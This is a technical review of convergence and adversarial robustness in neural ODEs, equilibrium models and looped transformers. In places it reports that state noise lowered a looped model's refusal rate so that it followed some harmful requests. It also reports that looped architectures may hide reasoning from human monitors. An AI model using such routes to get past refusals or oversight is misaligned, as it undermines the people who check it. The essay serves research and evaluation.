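Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, argue that earlier methods impose stability on regions that don't match the classifier's decision regions, and that this mismatch costs accuracy. Their network, Zubov-Net, learns the two together. Each class i has an equilibrium and a learned convex function V_i, which is zero there and positive elsewhere. They define

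W_i = 1 − e^(−V_i)

and the network picks the class with the smallest W_i.

A theorem by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov connects such a function to a basin. The basin is exactly the set where W is below 1, provided that W approaches 1 at the basin's edge, satisfies

dW/dt = −Φ(1 − W)

for some Φ that is positive away from the equilibrium, and meets a few milder conditions. Luo and colleagues penalise violations of this equation, and add a term that pushes the regions of different classes apart. They prove that if the violations are zero, the regions W_i < 1 together match the true basins, do not overlap, and provide a certified radius for each correctly classified image.

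That condition can't be met with more than one class. Each V_i is finite at every state, so each W_i is below 1 everywhere, and every class's region is the whole space. These regions overlap completely, which the theorem rules out when the violations are zero. The guarantees therefore describe a network that this training can at best approach. Luo and colleagues leave the theory of approximate solutions to future work.

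The evidence for robustness is also weak. Under ten steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, Zubov-Net kept 59.9% accuracy at a limit of 8/255 and 59.4% at 16/255, but doubling the permitted change should do much more damage. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 52.5% and 52.0% under the same attack, although PGD normally defeats such networks almost completely. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, Zubov-Net kept 6.8% and a LyaNet trained for the same paper kept 4.3%, compared with 25.1% for the best of three adversarially trained networks. Zubov-Net combined with TRADES kept 25.8%. This limit is twice the usual one, so low figures are unsurprising, but adversarial training clearly provided most of the protection.

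### Stopping early and taking finite steps

Even a correct stability theorem may not apply to the program that runs the network, because asymptotic stability concerns what happens as time goes to infinity, and a neural ODE stops at a finite time T. In the equation dz/dt = z − z³, for example, starting states of 0.1 and 0.2 both converge to 1. At time 1, however, they have reached 0.26 and 0.49, so the gap between them has more than doubled. The gap shrinks to 0.002 by time 5, but if the rest of the network reads the state at time 1, it receives the larger disturbance.

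By Grönwall's inequality, if g has Lipschitz constant C, the gap between two solutions at a finite time T is at most e^(CT) times the starting gap. *Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) used orthogonal layers to keep C small. But the bound always allows the gap to grow, because C measures how fast g changes, not whether it pulls states together or pushes them apart. Under the stronger PGD setting on CIFAR-10, the orthogonal network kept 11.4% accuracy, slightly less than the 12.6% of an ordinary neural ODE.

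On CIFAR-100, SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.0% at T = 1, 4.3% at T = 6 and 78.8% at T = 8. The jump could reflect stability taking effect over time, but an equation that shrinks disturbances also shrinks gradients, which could explain the jump too. Square, the attack that needs no gradients, can't confirm that harmful inputs had disappeared, because it was weak from the beginning: accuracy under it was 84.7% at T = 1 and 86.8% at T = 10. One could find out by taking the images that fooled the network at T = 1 and testing them again at T = 10.

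Forward invariance holds at every moment, so it avoids the problem of stopping early. But it is a property of the exact equation, and a solver moves in finite steps. Euler's method, the simplest solver, replaces z with z + h(z − z³), where h is the step size. From 1.5, the exact path falls to 1 and never leaves the interval between 0.5 and 1.5. With h = 0.9, the first Euler step lands at −0.19, on the wrong side of the boundary, and later steps converge to −1. With h = 0.1, the solver follows the true path and reaches 1.

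Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues may have had this problem. For networks with very large states, they checked the Lyapunov condition only at coarse time steps along each path. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 9.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 11.2% for ordinary training. They suggest that the coarse steps broke the condition their theorem needs. Luo and colleagues used a solver tolerance of 0.1 for training and 0.001 for validation, so even their training and validation programs approximated the equation differently.

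One remedy is to analyse the solver's steps directly, since each Euler step is an update map like those in equilibrium models. Near z = 1, an Euler step multiplies a small displacement by 1 − 2h, so the equilibrium attracts only if h is below 1. This condition covers only small displacements, so it does not rule out the jump from 1.5 with h = 0.9. A certificate for the program would have to show that no numerical step can leave the safe set, or that the solver's total error is too small to carry the state across the boundary.

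## Attacks on equilibrium models that have no built-in guarantee

The largest DEQs have no known contraction factor and no proof that a fixed point exists. Randomised smoothing can still certify them, but most of what researchers know about their robustness comes from attacking them. An attack can prove that a harmful input exists but can't rule one out, because it may fail only because it was weak.

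Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*, found that ordinary DEQs are vulnerable to small adversarial changes to their input, despite early hopes that the attractor would absorb such changes. They made adversarial training faster by solving for the harmful input and the fixed point together, but the accuracy of a very small DEQ on unaltered images fell from 78% to 55%.

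### Errors in the state and changes to the input

As the square-root example showed, an attractor corrects errors in the state but moves when the input changes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, separate the two effects. Let z(k) be the states for the original input x, and z′(k) the states for an altered input x′. Under plain iteration,

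‖z′(k+1) − z(k+1)‖ ≤ ‖f(z′(k), x′) − f(z′(k), x)‖ + ‖f(z′(k), x) − f(z(k), x)‖

The first term on the right is the error that the altered input adds at this step. Convergence shrinks only the second term, which is what remains of the gap from earlier steps.

In the step z → 0.9z + x, for example, an error of 0.01 in the state falls to 0.0012 after 20 steps and tends to zero. A change of 0.01 in x adds 0.01 at every step, so the resulting error in the state grows to 0.088 after 20 steps and approaches 0.1. This limit equals the contraction bound L‖x′ − x‖/(1 − κ), which *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) applies to adversarial inputs.

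In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues measured how well eight looped models recover from errors in the state by adding random noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. Three of the models, including Huginn, receive the prompt again at every loop. The other five, four versions of Ouro and a model called LoopUS, use it only as the starting state.

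In the three models with input injection, noise 50 times as large as the state changed the wording of answers but barely changed the proportions that were broken, fluent or refusals. This tolerance is expected because their training starts from random states. In the other five, noise four times as large as the state produced broken text or fluent text about something else, because only the state held the prompt. Noise twice as large as the state reduced Ouro-1.4B's refusal rate on safety-related requests from 73% to 25%, but it followed the harmful request in only 12 of the 73 cases where it stopped refusing.

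These tests used random noise and didn't alter the prompt that enters at every loop. An attacker who changed the prompt would still move the point at which the first three models settle. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rectified Looped Transformer* that disturbances can also grow as a standard looped transformer runs for longer. They made their model more robust to disturbed inputs by feeding each loop a mixture of the current state and the block's prediction, instead of the prediction alone.

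### An attack that raised accuracy

Yang, Pang and Liu attacked DEQs on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by up to 8/255. A normally trained DEQ with ten million parameters classified 92.53% of unaltered images correctly, but ten steps of PGD reduced this to 0%. Reading the answer from any of the second to eighth solver states also gave 0% under attack. The first state gave 2%, but it was only 39% accurate without an attack.

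They then used adversarial training, with at most eight solver iterations to find the state and seven to evaluate the implicit formula. The resulting network never came close to a fixed point. Its relative error, which is the residual divided by the size of f(z, x), stayed above 0.75 throughout. Its accuracy varied enormously with the attack:

| Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.24% |
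| PGD, 10 steps | Implicit formula | 79.97% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | Implicit formula | 80.10% |
| PGD, 10 steps | Unrolled | 37.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | Unrolled | 36.39% |
| Square | None | 5.95% |

The unrolled gradient comes from running a few more steps after the solver stops and differentiating through them. Even without gradients, the Square attack found changes that made the network misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly.

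PGD with the implicit formula made the network slightly more accurate. The formula assumes that the state is a fixed point, and away from one it can give a gradient with the wrong sign. For example, the iteration z → 3x − 2z has the fixed point x, so the implicit formula gives a slope of 1. But the iteration diverges when started from zero, and a program that stops after two steps returns −3x, whose slope is −3. An attacker who trusts the formula and lowers x to reduce the output will increase the output instead.

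Yang, Pang and Liu tried three ways to restore convergence. Strengthening the Jacobian penalty failed. Even at eight times the usual weight, the relative error stayed above 0.6, and the average spectral radius rose far above 1 during training. Allowing 18 iterations for the state and 20 for the gradient worked. PGD then left about 40% accuracy with either gradient, while Square, which uses less information, was again weaker and left 47%. Training with the unrolled gradient also worked, bringing the relative error down to 0.04 in eight iterations.

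### Separate solvers and misleading gradients

An evaluator can misjudge even a converged DEQ, because the solver that evaluates the implicit formula does not retrace the steps of the solver that found the fixed point. A standard attack therefore uses only the final state.

Yang, Pang and Liu tested stopping the solver early as a defence, using a DEQ trained with 50 solver iterations in both the forward and backward passes. Under a standard attack, an early state seemed to keep about 74% accuracy, compared with 37% for the final state. When they estimated gradients along the solver's path and aimed the attack at intermediate states, the early state's accuracy fell to 12.44%.

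An evaluator should check the residual on attacked inputs, with the solver settings that users will run. The attacks should estimate gradients in several ways, including some that follow the intermediate states, and target the state that produces the answer. At least one attack should use no gradients. If it lowers accuracy more than PGD does, the gradients are probably misleading. The evaluator should report the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

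A different architecture could make this easier. In *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025) designed a DEQ whose gradients can be calculated exactly, mainly to make training more stable and reduce computation. An evaluator could also use these gradients instead of choosing between approximations.

### Comparison with ordinary networks

Using their stronger attacks, Yang, Pang and Liu compared adversarially trained DEQs with ordinary networks of the same size.

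| Network | Parameters | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| DEQ | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| DEQ | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Under AutoAttack, the smaller DEQ is as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, and the larger DEQ is slightly more accurate than its counterpart. But AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so it should leave less accuracy than ten plain PGD steps. It does for the ordinary networks but leaves more for the DEQs. Yang, Pang and Liu think it overfits to the estimated gradients, so its accuracy figures for DEQs are probably too high. Both DEQs are slightly less accurate than their counterparts if we take the lower figure in each row.

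The DEQs also used a defence that averages all the solver's states before classifying. Without it, the strongest attack reduced the smaller DEQ's accuracy to 37.27% and the larger one's to 43.97%, well below the ordinary networks', so the fixed point alone gave these DEQs no advantage.

### Training the states along the way

Adversarial training normally corrects only the final state. Yang, Li and colleagues instead computed the training loss at a randomly chosen solver state, to make earlier states resistant to the attack too. They had also noticed that attacked images tended to produce less confident predictions, so they added a test-time method that adjusts the input slightly after every two solver iterations to make the prediction more confident. The attacked images converged as well as unaltered ones, so the residual could not have been used to detect them.

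They tested each method with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES. The table shows the lower of the two accuracies under PGD and AutoAttack. When attacking the DEQs with PGD, they tried 144 ways of estimating the gradient and kept the most damaging one.

| Network | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.51% | 49.14% |
| DEQ, neither method | 47.58% | 50.33% |
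| DEQ, random states | 48.09% | 49.64% |
| DEQ, adjusted input | 49.31% | 50.52% |
| DEQ, both methods | 43.79% | 51.50% |

The best DEQ beats ResNet-18 by 2.4 points, but a DEQ trained with TRADES alone already had half of that lead. The new methods have small and inconsistent effects. Training on random states slightly lowered the TRADES result. Combining the methods improved the result with TRADES but lowered it by almost four points with ordinary adversarial training. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that the combination suits TRADES because its penalty already limits the difference between predictions for original and altered images.

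Adjusting the input during testing also calls for caution, because Croce and colleagues found no significant benefit from the test-time defences they examined. Yang, Li and colleagues followed their advice and tried attacks made for one version of the network on the others. The complete system kept 55.18% accuracy under PGD designed for it and 55.19% under PGD designed for the version without input adjustment. The attacks do not seem to have differentiated through the adjustments, so an attack that did might be stronger.

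### Robustness without adversarial training

*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results for a different kind of settling network. Each layer sends signals to the layers before and after it, and the network's state evolves until it is steady. Equilibrium propagation trains the network by comparing this steady state with the one it reaches when its output is nudged towards the right answer.

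They built a network with four convolutional layers and compared it with a conventional one of similar design. Their measure was average accuracy over four attacks (PGD, CW, Square and AutoAttack) at a range of strengths:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Vision transformer | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Conventional, adversarially trained | 0.60–0.61 | 0.45–0.46 |

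The settling network's average accuracy under attack came close to that of the adversarially trained networks, although it saw no attacked images during training and lost no accuracy on unaltered images. It also handled natural corruptions, such as noise, better than the other networks, except for changes in contrast. The averages under attack include weak attacks, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies at 8/255 that Yang, Pang and Liu measured. Under PGD and AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks were clearly better.

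Mansingh and colleagues checked for misleading gradients. AutoAttack, which includes Square, gave results similar to PGD, and PGD became more effective as the network ran for longer, until the effect levelled off after about 70 steps. They argue that if settling had hidden the gradients, more steps should have weakened the attack. This is reasonable evidence that the gradients weren't misleading, though they tried fewer ways of estimating gradients than Yang, Li and colleagues did.

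Their explanation is less convincing. They suggest that the network removes small disturbances to the input as it settles, but they hold the image fixed throughout the run, so any disturbance in it keeps acting at every step. The robustness could equally come from the backward connections or the training rule, since the conventional network had neither. The method is also hard to scale. Results depend on the settings and the random starting weights, and reaching a steady state takes so long on ordinary hardware that the networks have to stay fairly shallow.

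More recent attack studies on DEQs are scarce. The robustness work that *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* reviewed in February 2026 ends in 2024.

### Inputs that prolong the computation

An attacker can also try to slow a network down. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys inputs that increase a model's running time or energy use. The answer may stay correct, so someone who monitors only accuracy can miss the attack. But a late answer can be useless, for example to a car that has to brake for a pedestrian.

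Such attacks work on models that do more computation for some inputs than for others. *A Panda?* (2020) studied networks that can stop at one of several early exits, and showed that input changes too small to see can delay the exit and waste the computation the design was meant to save.

Neural ODEs with adaptive solvers have the same weakness. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that the number of solver iterations is inversely proportional to the step size. An attacker therefore looks for inputs that force short steps. *AntiNODE* (Haque, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this on two datasets with three solvers and reports an efficiency loss of up to 335%, which presumably means that much extra computation. Inputs made for one solver or architecture also slowed others, so an attacker may not need access to the target model.

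Some looped language models, such as Ouro, give each loop a probability of being the last. Even without an attacker, these models can run for more loops than the average implied by those probabilities. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which the probabilities start at 33% for the first loop and end at 18% for the eighth, with an average of 3.7 loops. If the program waits until the running total passes 90%, it will run all eight loops, because the total after seven is 82%. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's halting rule triggered three to four loops after the predicted token had stopped changing. For LoopUS, the delay was almost 17 loops.

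A DEQ that runs until its residual is small should be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but published measurements are hard to find. The step tanh(2z + x) shows how large the effect could be. Near its upper fixed point, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about three steps of plain iteration at x = 0 but more than 400 at x = −0.5328, where the spectral radius is almost 1. The fixed point is also most sensitive to the input there, so an attacker who looks for inputs that converge slowly may also find ones where a small change moves the fixed point a lot.

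A known contraction factor κ limits the damage because it bounds the number of steps for every input. When κ is close to 1, though, that bound may be far above what a typical input needs, so an attacker may still be able to add many steps.

The usual defence is to cap the computation for each input, which Gu and colleagues call a work budget. For a DEQ, this means a maximum number of iterations. The cap preserves the running-time guarantee, but when an input reaches it, the model may compute its answer from a state far from any fixed point, and the evaluator's gradients are also unreliable at that state. An operator who needs both a deadline and a converged answer has to decide in advance how to handle those inputs, for example by rejecting them or passing them to a simpler model.

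## Looped transformers that settle without being forced to

Most looped language models have no known contraction factor and no proof that a fixed point exists, but several of them converge for almost every token. Whether a model converges depends mainly on how the input enters the loop and how many loops the developers used in training.

Huginn, a model by Geiping and colleagues, has the usual design of opening layers, a repeated block with input injection, and closing layers. At each loop, a learned matrix combines the current state and the opening layers' output into one vector of the normal length, which enters the block. In training, the developers chose the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, and calculated gradients through only the last few.

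*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, by Blayney and colleagues, compares Huginn with Parcae, Ouro and Retrofitted Llama. Parcae and Ouro had loops from the start, while Retrofitted Llama began as an ordinary language model with a billion parameters and its developers added the loop later.

| Model | Opening, repeated and closing layers | Loops in training | Input injection | Normalises after each loop | Settles |
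|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | Yes | No |

Blayney and colleagues ran each model for 128 loops on 256 school maths problems and measured how far each loop's state was from the state at loop 128. The distance fell quickly and stayed small in Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

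The models that settle have a separate fixed point at each layer of the loop. Call Huginn's repeated layers B₁ to B₄, and suppose a full pass through them maps a state z to itself. The state after B₁ is B₁(z), and applying B₂, B₃, B₄ and B₁ to it gives B₁(z) again. The state therefore passes through the same four points in every loop. A program that checks for convergence has to compare the same layer in successive loops, because the state keeps changing from one layer to the next even after it has converged.

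A few tokens never settle. Geiping and colleagues had noticed that some states in Huginn follow an orbit or slide steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found these patterns in about 0.02% of tokens when the maths problems had no system prompt, and in 0.14% after a long prompt describing Huginn's personality. With that prompt, 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. They chose the detection thresholds by eye, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the long prompt consistently raised the rate, so convergence on one kind of text does not guarantee convergence on another.

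### Tokens settle at different times

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, counted a token in Huginn as converged once its state changed by less than 2% in every later loop. Tokens in the same text converged after different numbers of loops, and some converged before tokens that preceded them. A token's position correlated only weakly with the number of loops it needed (rank correlation 0.14).

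A program can't use this definition to decide when to stop, because the definition depends on later loops. A token's state may barely move for ten loops and then move again, because it depends on the states of earlier tokens, some of which may still be changing.

This dependence between tokens also gives a way to test convergence. In every loop, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values for each token, which later tokens read. If the states settle, a program might save memory by keeping only the vectors from the last loop. Huang, Shi and colleagues proved that discarding the earlier vectors makes no difference in the limit if the stored vectors converge, each token's update is a contraction with a shared factor below 1, and the update is Lipschitz in the stored vectors.

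Two released Parcae models fail this test. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (Prairie, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharing the last loop's vectors raised perplexity from 11.9 to 34.2 in the 770M model and from 10.8 to about 17,000 in the 1.3B model. Each model converged both with and without sharing, but to a different fixed point in each case. After eight loops, the final states with and without sharing differed by up to 177% of their size, compared with at most 1.7% in two smaller Parcae models.

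Prairie and colleagues traced the failure to the first layer in the first loop. When the program also kept that layer's vectors from that loop, quality returned to normal. A disturbance in one layer of one loop had been enough to send the state to a different fixed point, which should not happen if every token's update is a contraction. These models therefore probably settle along their usual path without being contractions. Newly trained models of the same two sizes passed the test, so models trained in similar ways can differ in this respect.

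### Input injection and normalisation

Ouro is the only one of the four models without input injection, and Labovich proved that settling is of little use in such a network. A state of n numbers is a fixed point if it solves the n equations z = f(z). With as many equations as unknowns, the solutions are normally isolated points, like the points where two curves cross. Under a mild assumption, this holds for almost every choice of weights. The network then has only countably many fixed points, which could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If normalisation confines the state to a bounded region, there are only finitely many.

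The input can then only determine which of these fixed points the state reaches. There may still be enough fixed points to be useful, and some of Labovich's networks without injection did solve chess and sudoku problems. But their settled answers can't vary smoothly with the input and are hard to improve by training. With a spectral radius of 0.5, for example, 32 loops shrink the effect of a small change in the starting state by a factor of about four billion, so the gradient carries almost no information about which fixed point an input should lead to. When Labovich trained networks to compute running totals on strings of 32 bits and tested them on strings of 512, every network without injection scored zero.

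Ouro normally stops after four loops, while its state still depends on the prompt. Its drift may therefore be useful, because a version that ran until its state settled could give only answers from a fixed list.

With injection, every input can have its own fixed point, but the loop settles there only if the point attracts nearby states. Labovich found that outer normalisation, which rescales the state after each loop, makes this more likely. If rescaling shortens a state from length 10 to length 1, it shrinks a small sideways displacement tenfold and removes any small displacement along the state. This reduction is a factor in the loop's Jacobian and can bring its spectral radius below 1, which makes the fixed point attract. The input still enters every loop, so the fixed point can also vary smoothly with the input.

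In Labovich's sudoku tests, every converged state had a spectral radius below 1. The radius was substantially higher when calculated at the same states without the normalisation. The best network with outer normalisation beat the best one without it by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

Retrofitted Llama and Parcae show that a model can settle without outer normalisation. Blayney and colleagues also tested several placements of normalisation in 12-layer networks with random weights. None settled without injection. Most settled with it, but Ouro's arrangement remained unstable. In one network without injection, the state kept growing, so each loop's contribution became small by comparison. The direction of the state therefore barely changed between loops, which made the network appear to settle.

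Labovich calls attraction and dependence on the input necessary but not sufficient, because some networks that met both conditions still did badly. The conditions are also only local. Labovich's experiments used very small transformers, so it is unclear how far the results apply to large language models.

### Overthinking

A looped network overthinks when it reaches a correct answer and then loses it after more loops. Labovich credits Bansal and colleagues (2022) with showing that looped convolutional networks need input injection to avoid this.

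But injecting the input at every loop isn't enough to make a network settle. Suppose a network starts at 0 and should output its input x after four loops. The step z → z + x/4 gives exactly x at the fourth loop but 2x at the eighth. The step z → z + (x − z)/2 gives 0.94x at the fourth loop and 0.996x at the eighth, and then keeps approaching x. Training that always stops after four loops favours the first step because it is exact at that point, while training with random numbers of loops penalises it for overshooting later.

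The language models follow this pattern. Blayney and colleagues note that Ouro, which its developers trained with four loops, gets worse when it runs longer, while Huginn's performance stays level or improves. To test the effect of training depth directly, Prairie and colleagues trained models like Parcae at four sizes, with either a fixed or a random number of loops. Only the models with random loop counts converged.

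The way developers calculate gradients also matters. Huang, Shi and colleagues trained models with exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when they used gradients through all five training loops, but by at most 2% when they used gradients through only the last two, even though the number of training loops was still fixed. A plausible reason is that using gradients through fewer loops makes it harder for training to give each loop a different function.

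### Parcae's constraint

*Parcae* (2026) limits the part of the step that carries the old state forward. Its update has the form

z(k+1) = Az(k) + Be + R(z(k), e)

where e is the output of the opening layers, A and B are matrices, and R contains everything nonlinear. In the overshooting example, A is 1, and in the converging one it is 0.5. Parcae learns a diagonal matrix A and keeps its spectral radius below 1.

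This constraint keeps the state from growing without limit, provided that R is bounded. For example, if A shrinks every state to at most 0.9 times its length and the other terms together never exceed length 1, a state that starts at 0 never exceeds length 10.

But it doesn't guarantee convergence to a single fixed point. In the step z → 0.5z + 2 tanh(z), A is only 0.5, but the slope at 0 is 2.5, so states near 0 move away from it. A state that starts just above 0 ends near 4, and one that starts just below ends near −4.

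Blayney and colleagues measured the spectral radius of A in several trained models and found 0.24 for Huginn, 0.48 for Retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 for two other retrofitted models. They caution that the equation does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the state itself, so Huginn's 0.24 is hard to interpret. Even for the retrofitted models, the figures describe only A, while whether a fixed point attracts depends on the full Jacobian, which also includes the slope of R.

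A controlled experiment provides better evidence that A matters. Blayney and colleagues replaced A in a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with a single number, and trained separate versions with that number set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They trained with a random number of loops, averaging 8 and capped at 16, then ran the models for up to 128 loops. With A at 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran for more loops than in training. In the stable versions, the size of the state and the perplexity stayed level.

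This result is fairly clean because the versions differed only in A, but it comes from one small model. Perplexity stayed level, so the extra loops didn't help either. *Parcae* similarly found that the gains from extra loops at test time level off. Once a state has settled, more loops can neither worsen nor improve the answer. Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether this is desirable for reasoning or a restriction on it.

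### Using convergence to decide when to stop

In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) built the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), a seven-million-parameter transformer that solves puzzles by looping until its state settles. At each loop, the program finds the largest change the next update would make to any number in the state and divides it by the largest number in the updated state. It stops when this relative residual falls below a tolerance, set to 0.1 in their tests of adaptive computation.

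FPRM multiplies the state by learned scaling factors before each loop. If these factors are small enough to offset the Lipschitz constant of the layers, the step is a contraction. The factors start small, but training can change them, and the design does not limit the layers' Lipschitz constant. Movahedi and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may not be a contraction, and found that its state oscillates on some inputs without settling.

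They reduce these oscillations by moving only part of the way at each step, much as forward-backward splitting does for monotone networks:

z → ηf(z, x) + (1 − η)z

This changes each eigenvalue μ of the Jacobian to 1 − η + ημ. With η = 0.5, an eigenvalue of −1.2, which causes growing oscillations, becomes −0.1, so the oscillations die out quickly. An eigenvalue of 1.2 becomes 1.1 and still repels. The program lowers η whenever the residual stops improving. It calculates the residual from the full step, so a small η does not make the state look settled when it isn't.

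On a set of very hard sudoku puzzles, FPRM solved 94.2%, compared with 74.7% for TRM, another looped model of the same size. After training on sequences of length 32, FPRM also scored about 98% at length 128 on two tasks that require tracking a series of permutations, and it used more loops for longer sequences. On one of these tasks, a modified TRM scored 91% when it ran for its full number of loops, but only 65% when a trained module decided when to stop. Convergence was a better stopping signal there than a learned one. However, Movahedi and colleagues only counted the loops until the stopping rule triggered. They did not save the remaining computation for finished puzzles, which stayed in the batch until the last one had stopped. They did not test FPRM on language.

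The stopping rule guarantees only that the residual is small when the rule triggers. At a tolerance of 0.1, the next update would change each number by at most a tenth of the largest one. Even if κ were known to be 0.9, the bound r/(1 − κ) would allow an error as large as that largest number. The rule also doesn't test whether the answer is correct, and puzzle models can settle on wrong answers.

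The rule does not ensure that the program stops either, so the program still needs a maximum number of loops. FPRM's training procedure also ends a run when η becomes very small, whether or not the state has settled.

State-based stopping can also take much longer than the answer requires. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) found that a single slowly fading oscillation often delays FPRM's convergence. The oscillation keeps disturbing the rest of the state, which therefore settles no faster than the oscillation fades. If each loop multiplies the oscillation by −0.98, shrinking it a hundredfold takes 228 loops, even if the rest of the state could shrink that much in seven.

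Park and Rusch found that removing this oscillation once, close to the fixed point, made the state settle sooner without changing the answer. But suppressing it continually before the answer had stabilised reduced accuracy. The oscillation seems to be part of how the model finds the answer early in a run, so engineers can't simply filter it out.

A program can instead stop when its output stabilises. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) adapts FPRM to choose actions in games and simulated robot tasks. The program stops when two successive loops give nearly the same probabilities for each action, much like the rule Huginn's developers tried for words. In the box-pushing puzzles it solved, it used more loops when more pushes remained.

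This rule ignores movement that doesn't affect the output. But like a residual test, it can stop the loop too early when the iteration starts slowly, as in the earlier example of tanh(2z + x) starting from 0.

### Looping in deployed models

No frontier developer had publicly confirmed using a looped transformer in a deployed model by early September 2026. However, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a 1 September report in The Information that OpenAI's Astra had a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Later coverage identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping. Safety researchers were alarmed because looping allows a model to do more of its reasoning in internal vectors and less in text that people can read.

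Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day that the computation in OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, was less than twice as deep as in GPT-4 (IT之家, *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议*, 2026). He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses loops. A week later, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still called the claims about Astra's architecture rumours.

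Pachocki's figure isn't enough to determine how many loops Astra might use. If Astra has about as many distinct layers as GPT-4, it could repeat them at most once, which would leave little time for its state to settle. If it has far fewer, it could loop many times within the same limit. Researchers can measure convergence in Huginn, Parcae and Ouro because their weights are public, but researchers outside OpenAI can't run the same tests on Astra.

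## Models that settle on a wrong answer

A short program can check a Sudoku answer by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the original clues are unchanged. Researchers can therefore use small looped models that solve these puzzles to measure convergence and correctness separately.

One such model is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has about 27 million parameters and was trained on altered copies of 1,000 very hard puzzles. It applies the same block, called a segment, up to 16 times, with the puzzle as input each time. It solves 55% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a large collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles.

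HRM's training method assumes that a solved state is a fixed point. It omits the factor (I − J)⁻¹ from the DEQ gradient formula and uses the gradient through a single segment. This approximation is reasonable only if the state has stopped changing and J is small.

Ren and Liu (2026) tested this assumption in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*. It held on the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, where later segments never changed a correct answer. But on very easy puzzles, with only one row or one cell left blank, HRM stayed stable only about 75% of the time. In some runs the first two segments gave the right answer and later ones replaced it. More rarely, HRM got a puzzle with a single empty cell wrong in every segment. This is possible because it writes out the whole grid each time and can change the clues.

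Ren and Liu blame the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles, so HRM had little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. They added a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in, which they call data mixing. Data mixing eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

### Four kinds of run

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single hard puzzle it usually drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never does. Ren and Liu plotted the path of the state in two dimensions and found four patterns:

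- **Trivial success:** the state reaches the solution within a few segments and stays there.
- **Non-trivial success:** the state lingers around one point for many segments, then jumps away and reaches the solution.
- **Trivial failure:** the state wanders or oscillates without finding anything.
- **Non-trivial failure:** the state converges to a spurious fixed point, and the error remains high.

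For one non-trivial success, researchers restarted HRM from many points on a plane containing both the incorrect fixed point and the correct one. A clear boundary divided the plane, much like the one between the two basins of tanh(2z + x). HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started on the same side as the correct fixed point, but otherwise it got stuck for a varying number of segments or permanently.

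The wrong grids are often nearly right. Ren and Liu counted conflicts, meaning extra copies of a digit in a row, column or box. The count was lower at the spurious fixed point than at neighbouring states, and it rose slightly along the straight line to the correct fixed point before falling to zero. HRM may therefore behave like a method that reduces conflicts and gets stuck in a local minimum, though Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that it works this way.

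A state that eventually leaves a point was never in that point's basin. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) describe these delays better in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*. They found that states linger near saddles, fixed points that attract from most directions and repel along a few. Decoding the state near a saddle gave an almost correct answer, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze path that ran into a dead end.

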